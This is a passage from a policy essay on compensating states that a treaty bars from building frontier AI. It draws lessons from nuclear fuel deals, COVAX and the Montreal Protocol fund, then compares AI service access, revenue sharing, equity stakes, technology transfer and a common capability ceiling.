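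The longest dispute over Article IV concerns enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and the same machines can enrich it further for use in a bomb. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and the parties had not agreed on what its inalienable right included. Iran argues that the right covers enrichment. The United States has stressed that it applies only to peaceful activities that conform with the rest of the treaty. An American statement in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* dismissed as "spurious" complaints by states that others were wrongly blocking their access to technology.

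The states without nuclear weapons have also lost some of the leverage they started with. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. States without the weapons could have used that decision to demand more help with nuclear energy or more progress on the disarmament talks that Article VI requires. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. States without the weapons can still withdraw at three months' notice, but they cannot amend the treaty without the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

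### Fuel for Tarapur

India never joined the treaty, so it dealt with the United States under a separate contract, giving up some independence in return for cheap finance and a promise of fuel. In 1963 it agreed to buy two American reactors for Tarapur, near Bombay. The Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* recounts that India turned down a French offer of reactors free of inspection because the United States offered a favourable loan. The United States promised to supply the enriched uranium for thirty years, and India agreed to use no other.

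In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, India had promised both countries that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The United States responded by organising the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

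The Tarapur fuel then began to arrive late. In March 1978 the government told the Parliament of India (1978) that a consignment of 7.6 tonnes, due the previous September, had been delayed while the US Congress considered a bill on non-proliferation. President Carter had announced on a visit in January that the shipments would be made. In March he signed the bill, which required countries that wanted American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused to do so.

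Carter tried to keep supplying the fuel. His *Executive Order 12055* (1978) authorised one shipment on the grounds that withholding it would seriously damage America's own non-proliferation aims. In a joint statement in June 1978, quoted by Basu, he pledged to make every effort "consistent with American law" to maintain the supply. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, considered two more applications for fuel and voted unanimously against both. The first one listed in its *Memorandum and Order* (1980) was for almost 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to at most 2.7 per cent, far below weapons grade. Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Carter that the commissioners had rejected the State Department's view that the new inspection rule did not apply to these exports.

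Carter overruled the commission in June 1980 and authorised the export of all 39,718 kilograms, according to his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980). The older application had by then been pending for nearly two years. The House voted 298 to 97 to block the export, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), but blocking it required both houses, and the Senate sided with Carter by two votes. The United States and India eventually agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. China and Russia each supplied the plant later.

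Each side could accuse the other of breaking faith first. India had used peaceful assistance to make an explosive, and the United States had applied a new law to an old contract. A future AI supplier might have an equally good reason to stop, but hospitals in the excluded state would still lose access. Carter's pledge also shows that a promise to supply only as far as domestic law permits is weak, because the supplier's legislature can change the law.

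India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and still refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it later gained access to civilian nuclear trade. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes how the Bush administration persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from some of its rules in 2008. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection and kept its weapons programme. France then sold it 300 tonnes of uranium, and the United States agreed to let it reprocess American fuel. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology could see that a country which had refused was getting the technology too. The same could happen under an AI treaty if builder states later made a special deal with a state that had stayed outside it and become too important to exclude.

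### Iran's share in Eurodif

In the 1970s Iran tried to secure its nuclear fuel by buying part of a supplier. Eurodif, founded in 1973, enriched uranium at a plant in France for the countries that financed it. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the output. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment services. French law alone governed the plant, and only France had access to the technology. Iran did not give up a right to enrich as part of the deal, so the money was an investment.

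Iran's $1 billion loan for a French enrichment plant secured it no uranium. The plant opened in 1979, but after that year's revolution the new Iranian government cancelled the contract and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power. The two countries spent more than a decade arguing over who owed what. By the time they settled at the end of 1991, Iran had changed its mind and was asking for its fuel. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. It repaid Iran a total of $1.6 billion in principal and interest, but American prices had more than doubled in the meantime, so the repayment was worth less than the original loan.

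Iran also kept an indirect stake in Eurodif. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran's atomic energy organisation held 40 per cent of Sofidif, which held 25 per cent of Eurodif, giving Iran 10 per cent overall. Under the 1991 agreements, the stake entitled Iran to dividends but not to technology or enriched uranium. In 2007 France was blocking the dividends too, because the UN Security Council had ordered states to freeze the organisation's funds.

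Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium. The history only partly supports this. France refused to deliver in the 1990s, but Iran had cancelled in 1979, and a supplier cannot hold a tenth of a factory's output for a customer who has stopped paying. The arrangement failed because neither side had planned for a change of government. Eurodif did reliably supply other customers, eventually exporting fuel to almost 100 reactors worldwide.

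France also had a reason for refusing to share the technology. Urenco, the other European enrichment consortium, shared more with its partners, and A. Q. Khan stole its centrifuge designs for Pakistan's bomb. The Washington Institute notes that he later passed them to Iran and Libya. Eurodif avoided that danger by keeping its partners out of the plant, which left Iran with an expensive share it could not use.

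### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 came closest to compensating a state for halting its nuclear program. North Korea had a small reactor that made plutonium and was building two larger ones, planned at 50 and 200 megawatts. It agreed to freeze all three, along with the plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel, to let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze, and eventually to dismantle everything. It also agreed to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had threatened to leave. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that American intelligence thought North Korea had probably already made at least one nuclear weapon.

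The *Agreed Framework* (1994), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed the United States to arranging two modern reactors for North Korea, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Their design made it harder to divert material to weapons. Until the first one was running, North Korea would get up to 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also move towards normal relations, and the United States would formally assure North Korea that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against it.

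American officials described the oil sent to North Korea as compensation for lost energy, including the energy that the two unfinished reactors would have produced. Full compensation has to count that future output. Manyin (2005), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, calculates that the oil roughly matched the energy lost in the shutdown. The new reactors would have provided nearly eight times the capacity of the old programme.

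The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), an international consortium, had to deliver all this. The schedule called for 150,000 tonnes of oil in the first year and 500,000 in each of the next six, a total of 3.15 million tonnes by October 2001. KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002) puts deliveries at about 3.10 million tonnes by the end of 2001, and KEDO shipped the missing 45,665 tonnes the following February. The oil came almost in full, but often late. At a 1998 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-652*), a senator complained that KEDO had delivered only 152,000 tonnes so far that year and could buy little more because it owed $47 million. North Korea had meanwhile begun maintenance work at its plutonium plant. Congress had to approve the American share of the funding each year, and from 1998 it required the president to certify progress in talks with North Korea first.

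North Korea never received the reactors it was promised. Workers finished levelling the site in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. By then, the first reactor was not expected before 2008 (Arms Control Association, *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, 2022). North Korea caused part of the delay. It soured relations by firing a long-range missile in 1998, and in 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over their contracts. KEDO, the consortium building the reactors, replaced them with about 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

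Inspections created a deadlock in which each side waited for the other to go first. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. The United States wanted inspections to start early because they would take three or four years. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed*, KEDO warned North Korea in 2002 that unless inspections began that year, heavy equipment would arrive after 2005 and the 2008 date would be in danger. North Korea pointed to a confidential minute under which it had to allow inspections only after the turbines and generators had arrived.

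In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied having said so, though it later acknowledged that the programme existed. KEDO suspended its oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its reactors, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and declared in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO stopped building the new reactors in December 2003 and abandoned the project in May 2006.

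The two sides blamed each other for the collapse of the Agreed Framework. The leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea declared that North Korea's enrichment programme violated the Framework and three other commitments. North Korea's reply, collected in Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, went through the Framework article by article. It argued that North Korea had frozen its facilities for eight years and received only a prepared site, so it would be short of 1,000 megawatts in 2003 and 2,000 the year after. It also said that the United States had kept its sanctions, called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" and listed it as a possible nuclear target. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the US secretary of state said North Korea had declared the agreement nullified, while North Korea held that American actions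 had already made it invalid.

North Korea's breach was serious, and the late reactors did not excuse it. But some American officials already wanted to end the agreement. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the intelligence about enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". KEDO also used its deliveries to apply pressure. Brookings (2006) describes an "invisible slowdown", in which the consortium cut work on the reactors to a minimum while the project officially continued. North Korea could see that work had slowed, but it had no institution to appeal to.

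Cutting off the oil gave the United States little leverage. China's fuel exports to North Korea nearly doubled over the next two years, and North Korea still had the reactors and spent fuel it had frozen. Electricity may also have been the wrong form of compensation. In its October statement North Korea asked for a legally binding promise of non-aggression, and if it wanted weapons mainly for its security, no quantity of oil could have replaced them. Still, the Framework kept the plutonium reactors shut for eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, thought that without it North Korea might have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. The countries funding the freeze got several years of what they wanted, while North Korea had to stop at once and was due the largest part of its compensation only at the end.

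### The United Arab Emirates and the fuel bank

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a similar promise in 2009 and has kept it. In an agreement with the United States that took effect that December, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, which its own law already prohibited. In return, it could buy American nuclear technology. The United States also agreed not to give better terms to any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If it did, the UAE could ask to renegotiate.

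The UAE then ordered four large reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. The first began supplying electricity in 2020 and the fourth entered commercial operation in 2024. The four reactors produce about a quarter of the country's power. The UAE signed fuel contracts in 2012 with six companies, including Russian, French and British firms, so no single government could stop all of its supply.

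This success is only limited evidence that benefits can compensate for giving up the right to build. The UAE had no enrichment plant and no urgent reason to want one, since enriching fuel for four reactors would probably have cost more than buying it. It also paid for the reactors itself. It gave up an option of uncertain value and got quick access to a market with several competing sellers. Still, a rich country with good alternatives was willing to renounce a sensitive technology, and it valued the equal-treatment clause, which protects it from the kind of grievance that India's exemption created.

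The UAE also gave $10 million to an international nuclear fuel bank, a reserve meant to protect countries whose fuel supply is cut off for political reasons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, had offered $50 million for it in 2006, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, if governments raised another $100 million. The United States and the European Union were the largest governmental donors. The IAEA owns the bank, which is at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan, and filled it in late 2019.

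The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to make fuel for one typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, which could power a large city for about three years. A country can apply if its supply has broken down, it cannot buy fuel commercially or from another government, and inspectors have found no diversion of its nuclear material. It pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the money to restock. The country does not have to give up the right to enrich. Several developing countries had worried that a fuel bank would become a pretext for taking that right away, and this assurance helped win them over.

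By 2025 no country had drawn on the reserve. Perhaps its existence deters suppliers from cutting anyone off, but more likely the ordinary fuel market has worked well enough that nobody has needed it. The bank is also small. It could fuel only one reactor, and the UAE alone has four, each bigger than that. If a supplier cut off several countries at once, they could exhaust the bank quickly. Uranium's great advantage as a reserve is that it keeps for decades and does not become obsolete, whereas a stored AI model would fall behind within months.

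### Vaccines without factories

COVAX was a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Gavi (an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries), the World Health Organization and a research coalition set it up in 2020. Richer members were to pay for their own doses, and donors were to pay for those of 92 poorer countries. No country promised not to make vaccines, but most of the 92 had no factory that could make them, so they depended on the scheme much as a state barred from building AI would depend on a supplier.

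COVAX aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. Rich governments had signed their own contracts earlier and bought most of the first year's production, so COVAX often had to wait behind them even when it had money.

COVAX relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, which was producing the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government held back exports to supply Indians first. COVAX warned at once that 90 million doses due in March and April would be late. In mid-May UNICEF, which handled the deliveries, said that COVAX was about to ship its 65 millionth dose and should by then have shipped at least 170 million. Exports to COVAX did not resume until November.

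The Indian government stopped supplying vaccines because it faced one of the worst outbreaks of the pandemic, not to punish anyone. Few governments would have sent vaccines abroad while their own hospitals ran out of oxygen. Averages are misleading in the cutoff model because of this pattern, in which supply stops when everybody needs it. Builder states might do the same if a cyberattack left them short of computing power, and a recipient that had never quarrelled with them would lose its service too.

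Donated doses filled part of the gap, but many arrived with little warning and only weeks before they expired. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Although it reached its original target about two years late, its organisers estimated that it had prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries and territories.

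In June 2021 WHO announced a centre in South Africa that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers elsewhere. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of the virus. Moderna and Pfizer, which had successful mRNA vaccines, declined to share their methods. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, used published information about Moderna's vaccine to make a laboratory-scale version by February 2022. The programme has since shared its methods with partners in about fifteen countries.

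The hub came too late to supply any doses for the emergency, and by 2025 it still had no approved vaccine. During those years a person who needed protection was far better off with COVAX. But a foreign government could halt COVAX's shipments, and it cannot take back what engineers in Cape Town have learned. Published information was also of limited use without the developer's help. Moderna had said it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic, yet Afrigen still had to work out for itself much of what Moderna already knew, which fits Mormina's point about tacit knowledge.

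WHO's members tried to do better in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. Countries that shared samples and genetic data on new pathogens would in effect receive these products in return, an exchange similar to the one in the Nagoya Protocol.

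A share of current production is a better promise than a place in the queue, because WHO's supply would grow as factories produced more. A government could still block that supply by banning exports. The agreement provides for technology transfer only on mutually agreed terms, so companies could refuse to share their methods.

The agreement leaves the hardest details to an annex, including which manufacturers must take part and what each would sign. When the Assembly adopted the main text in 2025, it gave negotiators a target of May 2026 for presenting the annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. For now, its percentages are an agreed aim and do not bind any company.

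### Paying to save the ozone layer

The most successful payment was for cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These cheap chemicals, used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had to act first because they had caused most of the damage, while developing countries that used little per person got ten extra years.

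China and India still refused to join. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators, and they saw no reason to pay extra for those refrigerators to repair damage that others had caused. Their refusal mattered because both could make CFCs themselves, and their growth could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more, mainly in case China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

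The fund pays what the treaty calls agreed incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of doing the same thing without the banned chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $1 million on new equipment. The substitute costs it $200,000 more a year than CFCs did, but the new process saves $50,000 a year in other materials. If the fund covers two years of running costs, the incremental cost is

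1,000,000 + 2 × (200,000 − 50,000) = $1.3 million.

If a company from a rich country owned 30 per cent of the factory, the fund would leave out that share and pay $910,000. It also caps what it spends per kilogram of chemical avoided, so that it pays for the cheapest reductions first.

The word "agreed" matters because applicants have a reason to exaggerate. So the fund works from invoices, equipment lists and past consumption, and sends projects through UN agencies and the World Bank, which check them. It also does not pay to convert capacity installed after July 1995. Otherwise a company could have built a new CFC plant just to be paid to close it, which is Nozick's worry about people who threaten a danger only to be bought off.

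In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories in stages over about ten years. It released the money in instalments as auditors confirmed each cut. This resembles paying a state not to build AI, except that one can estimate a chemical factory's future profits from its accounts.

Developing countries stopped nearly all production and use of CFCs by 2010, as the Montreal Protocol required. The parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances they agreed to control, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040. There was at least one serious breach. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the findings became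 public and Chinese authorities began to act.

The payment worked for several reasons other than its generosity. Families wanted cold refrigerators and did not care which gas cooled them, so substitutes for CFCs still gave them what they wanted. In Goodin's terms, the substitutes replaced people's means without changing their ends. The new machines were also in the recipients' own factories, where donors could not switch them off. Every country gave up the same chemicals, so the ban did not permanently divide countries into producers and customers. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made refusing the money less attractive.

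Control of the fund also mattered. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from donor countries. Decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither side can set the price alone. Some inequalities remained. Some Indian companies that wanted to manufacture a leading substitute could not get a licence from its foreign owners on terms they would accept, because the fund could pay for technology but could not make a company sell it.

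### Supply, substitutes and payment

Benefits already installed and working in the recipient's territory were much safer than those that required continued deliveries. The UAE has its reactors, and Chinese factories kept their new equipment, while the fuel for Tarapur, the oil for North Korea and the vaccines for COVAX all depended on suppliers' willingness to send the next shipment. But a physical asset is no use until it is finished. North Korea received almost all of its oil but no electricity from a reactor site that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It would have been better off with many small power plants delivered one at a time than with two large ones at the end.

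The promises also failed, predictably, when the party making them did not control the supply. Carter wanted to send uranium to India and had to fight a regulator and Congress to do it. KEDO had to raise its oil money from governments each year, and COVAX had contracts with a company whose government could block its exports. A recipient should ask who else could stop the delivery, and whether those parties have promised anything.

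The harm from a broken promise depended on whether the recipient had a substitute. India could get fuel for Tarapur from France, and North Korea could get fuel from China, so both could withstand the loss of American supplies. In the spring of 2021 there was hardly any spare vaccine, and countries waiting for COVAX had no other supplier. A substitute that takes years to develop, such as the vaccine hub in Cape Town, therefore has to be started long before an emergency. Substitutes could also weaken the original supplier's leverage, as when Chinese fuel made it easier for North Korea to abandon the freeze.

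Compensation worked best where the loss was narrow and measurable. The Multilateral Fund could inspect a factory and calculate its extra costs. No one could calculate what nuclear weapons were worth to North Korea's government, and more oil would not have answered its complaint about American threats. The countries that bargained successfully over the ozone layer also had leverage. China and India got a fund because the treaty could have failed without them, and the smallest countries benefited from a rule that larger ones had won.

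These cases are a weak basis for prediction because there are only a few of them, and they were chosen for their resemblance to the bargain over AI and their good records. Dramatic failures tend to be better documented than quiet successes. Dozens of countries have bought nuclear fuel from abroad for decades without any trouble, but few histories cover those purchases. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these cases that such bargains fail half the time.

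The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. The UAE was rich, friendly to its suppliers and had many of them, and any of these might explain why its agreement held. North Korea was poor, hostile and secretive. The nuclear examples are not independent, because they involve many of the same governments. The technology also changed slowly in every case. A reactor ordered in 2009 was still worth having when it opened in 2020, and a CFC-free refrigerator from 1995 still kept food cold a decade later, but a frontier AI model might be obsolete before inspections were under way.

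## Services, revenue, technology and votes compared

States allowed to build AI could compensate those that are not in several ways. It helps to compare these by which loss each makes good, how easily the builder states can withdraw it, and whether it spreads the danger that the ban exists to contain. Dennis and colleagues distinguish resources, access and proceeds, which together cover most of what a treaty might offer. Votes need separate treatment because they give a country a part in decisions.

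### What makes a service valuable

Access to a model through an API is the easiest compensation to promise, because companies in the builder states already sell it. Its value depends on details a treaty could easily leave unspecified.

The value of shared access depends partly on the age of the model. A government that guards its newest systems might offer models one, two or three generations old. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by only some months, so a service two generations behind could be worse than a model the country can download for free. A promise of access to models within, say, six months of their first commercial release would keep its value much better than a promise of a particular model, which loses value every month.

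Suppliers can also restrict what a model does. They can train it to refuse certain subjects, filter its answers, or offer only a narrow system for one purpose. A filter that stops a terrorist from asking about viruses may also stop a vaccine laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would work with recipient governments and local businesses to identify their needs, and could set fair prices, train users and build infrastructure. Such a body could also decide which laboratories to exempt from the filter, which might help the country more than a larger allowance of requests.

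A limit on requests per second can delay requests even when it is high enough for the day's total. Suppose the country of forty million has 200,000 doctors and nurses who each send 50 requests a day, making 10 million in all. A limit of 120 requests a second allows 10.4 million in 24 hours. But if the hospitals send nearly all their requests within a ten-hour working day, the limit allows only 4.3 million in that time, and more than half the requests have to wait.

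A supplier that monitors requests can catch people who misuse the model, but it also learns what the country's companies and ministries are working on. A trade ministry could hardly use the service to prepare for talks with the supplier's own government. Forbidding the supplier to monitor requests would probably not help, because it can't safely offer foreigners a strong model without monitoring. The country might have to choose between an older model it can use privately and a newer one that is monitored, and it would probably want some of each.

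A good AI service can give hospitals, schools and most firms what they would have got from a national model. If the treaty caps the price, the country also regains some of its lost bargaining power. The service does little for engineers who wanted to build models or for an army that wanted independence. The supplier can also cut it off within hours, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

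### A share of the revenue

An advantage of money is that the country receiving it decides how to spend it. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), the best-known plan for sharing AI profits, proposes that AI developers bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The pledge would come from the companies, with no treaty behind it. As with a progressive income tax, a company would give up a higher percentage of each extra dollar as its profits rise. The brackets depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

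*Democratising AI* (2023) gives 1 per cent of world output as an example of the threshold. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit reached $1.2 trillion, which no company has come near. If a company made $2 trillion and had pledged 10 per cent of its profit above the threshold, it would pay $80 billion on the extra $800 billion. Shared equally among the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China, that is about $12 each.

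The high threshold makes the pledge easy to sign, since a company that doubts it will ever earn so much gives up very little. It also makes the pledge poor compensation for a ban under which excluded states start to lose something the day they sign. The clause applies only when an individual company becomes extremely rich, so ten companies could each earn 0.9 per cent of world output, nearly $11 trillion between them, and owe nothing. The threshold would also rise with the world economy, so if output doubled to $240 trillion, the company with $2 trillion in profit would fall below it.

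A treaty could instead take a fixed share of revenue from the first dollar. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. If both figures are right, their combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion. A 5 per cent share would be about $6.75 billion a year, or about $1 for each person outside the United States and China.

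For the country of forty million, that comes to about $42 million a year. At 2025 prices, this would buy some 1,300 H100 chips, enough to exceed the draft treaties' training limit in under two weeks. But the country would have to save for about 26 years to afford the leading training run of 2026, as Abecassis and colleagues price it. The figures are also based on revenue, so a company that spends more than it earns would have to find the money elsewhere. If the builder states paid only the ten countries most likely to build, each would get $675 million. That would better match the size of their losses but leave the poorest countries with nothing.

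Growth could make these sums much larger. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $11 trillion after four years, and the same 5 per cent would be worth about $84 a person. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, puts the value of automating the whole economy at something like $40 trillion a year. Five per cent of that would be $2 trillion, or about $308 for each person outside the two leading countries and over $12 billion a year for the country of forty million. He also notes that naively extrapolating Anthropic's recent growth would put its revenue at $10 trillion in two years, but he does not expect that to happen.

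A percentage suits this bargain better than a fixed sum. If AI came to do most of the world's work, a country that had accepted $42 million a year would have sold its right to build for very little, and that is also when it would most regret having no models of its own.

Excluded states have mixed interests in how large AI profits become. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which models how governments can turn AI profits into public income, finds that opening a concentrated market to competition may make it fairer but can shrink the profit available to share. The country wants competition to lower the prices it pays for AI, but its revenue share would earn more from an expensive monopoly. Because only 5 per cent is spread over 6.5 billion people, it should prefer competition. If a monopoly raised the country's AI bill by $1 billion, 5 per cent of that would be shared out,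 and the country would receive less than 1 per cent of the shared amount, about $300,000.

How the money is paid also matters. *Democratising AI* warns that philanthropy redistributes wealth inconsistently, and revenue from an ordinary tax on AI companies would go to the governments that levy it, mostly in the builder states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests AI development funds run by the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. Such funds could stop a recipient government from spending the money on smuggled chips, but they would also take away its freedom to choose, which is the main reason to prefer money.

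### Shares in the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people and governments everywhere should be able to own part of the companies that build AGI. In his fullest example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares around the world. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, can buy them, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

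Bostrom would let the company separate profits from votes by issuing three classes of share. Each share earns the same profit, but in his illustration a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. Only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two, and the company might reserve class C for its founders and other key parties. If the company issued 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, class A holders would receive 90 per cent of the profits but cast under 8 per cent of the votes, while class C holders would cast 85 per cent. A country with only class A shares could therefore own a large part of the company and have almost no say in it.

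Bostrom mainly compares global share ownership with an AI project owned outright by the US government, which would shut out 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He estimates the inequality of each using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, and global share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. He responds by asking "compared to what?", and adds that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf.

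His answer works as an argument against nationalisation but is weaker as a defence of the bargain. An excluded state can compare owning shares with being free to build, as well as with a worse form of exclusion. It would also normally have to buy the shares. If its pension fund buys $1 billion of them at the market price, the fund has exchanged one asset for another of equal value, so the country has not been compensated. Shares would count as compensation only if the builder states gave them away or sold them below the market price.

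Free shares would still be a good way to replace lost profits, because their value rises when AI does well. A country that needed a large sum at once could also sell them. But owning shares would not guarantee access to the company's products. Bostrom thinks the American government might restrict exports of the best systems, and that rivals such as China might therefore keep building even if they owned much of AGI Corp. A host government could also seize foreigners' shares or block their dividends, as France did with Iran's stake in Eurodif. Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would make this less likely, because powerful people in many countries would stand to lose money.

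### Giving away technology without lifting the ban

Technology transfer comes closest to replacing what the ban took away. If builder states gave the country chips, weights, training methods and experienced teachers, it could repair and adapt its own systems and eventually make better ones, and nobody could withdraw the knowledge its engineers had learned. But a state that can make the next frontier model can also break the ban, so complete technology transfer would amount to restoring the right to build.

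Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine redistribution, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms and data to developing countries, and cites the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent. The effect of this proposal depends on what the controls are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses sending compute to poorer countries for equity, but notes the worry that agreeing on how to use it responsibly becomes harder if many states have a lot of it.

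Narrow models are a partial answer. A system that reads chest scans or forecasts floods would help the country, and its engineers could take it apart and improve it without coming much closer to a general-purpose frontier model. Some narrow systems are dangerous, particularly those that design proteins or viruses, so builder states would still have to choose carefully which ones to share. A collection of narrow tools would also be a poor substitute for a general model in unplanned work, such as advising a government in an unfamiliar crisis.

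A country denied the right to build could also be given compute that can run models but not train them. It could then keep weights on its own soil, which would protect it against a sudden cutoff. But the same chips usually do both, so a builder state would need inspectors, or hardware that detects and blocks large training runs. Kokotajlo lists kits for converting data centres to inference only among the things engineers should develop now, so a treaty signed today could not rely on them. Running many copies of a powerful model can also be dangerous, even on chips that cannot train one.

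Belfield suggests a middle course in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A central project would train the model and send the weights securely to a licensed company or agency in each participating country. The licence holder could fine-tune the weights and serve local users. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations abroad. Inspectors would check that the licence holder did not copy the weights or add dangerous abilities, much as they check that nobody diverts reactor fuel. The analogy is less reassuring about theft, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, while stealing enough uranium for a bomb means moving heavy, countable material. Belfield reports that no AI company yet protects its weights well enough to keep out organised criminals, let alone a hostile state.

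The country could also keep training models below the treaty's limit. This would keep its engineers in practice, produce models in its own languages, and give its officials colleagues who understand the technology the government is buying. Of all these partial answers, this does the most to satisfy the country's wish to contribute. But a limit on computation does not limit models' abilities for long. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had originally taken 81 times as much computation. The builder states would then have to lower the limit, which would take back part of the compensation, or accept that the permitted models were becoming dangerous. The MIRI draft would ban research into efficiency to avoid this, but that would close off some of the most interesting work left to the country's scientists.

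These measures would help most with losses that do not depend on being at the frontier. None of them would let a state defend itself without foreign help against an attacker with the best models, because it would need the same capacity that the builder states want to keep from spreading under a partial ban.

### A common ceiling

The conflict largely disappears if the builder states accept the same limit as everyone else. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026 as part of the scenario *AI 2040*, recommends this. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

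Kokotajlo, a co-author, says the other rules would let those behind catch up. If nobody may let AI rapidly improve itself, and everybody publishes their methods, the leaders cannot stay far ahead. By the mid-2030s, companies in several countries would have systems better than top human experts, and they would all pause there while researchers work out how to control anything stronger. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could see what those companies were doing.

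The treaty in *Plan A* forbids every state from reaching a certain level of AI capability, while the bargain forbids only certain states. Giving the country of forty million the leaders' methods would not defeat the *Plan A* treaty, because the country's companies could go as far as anyone else's. The country would have little to be compensated for beyond what every state gives up.

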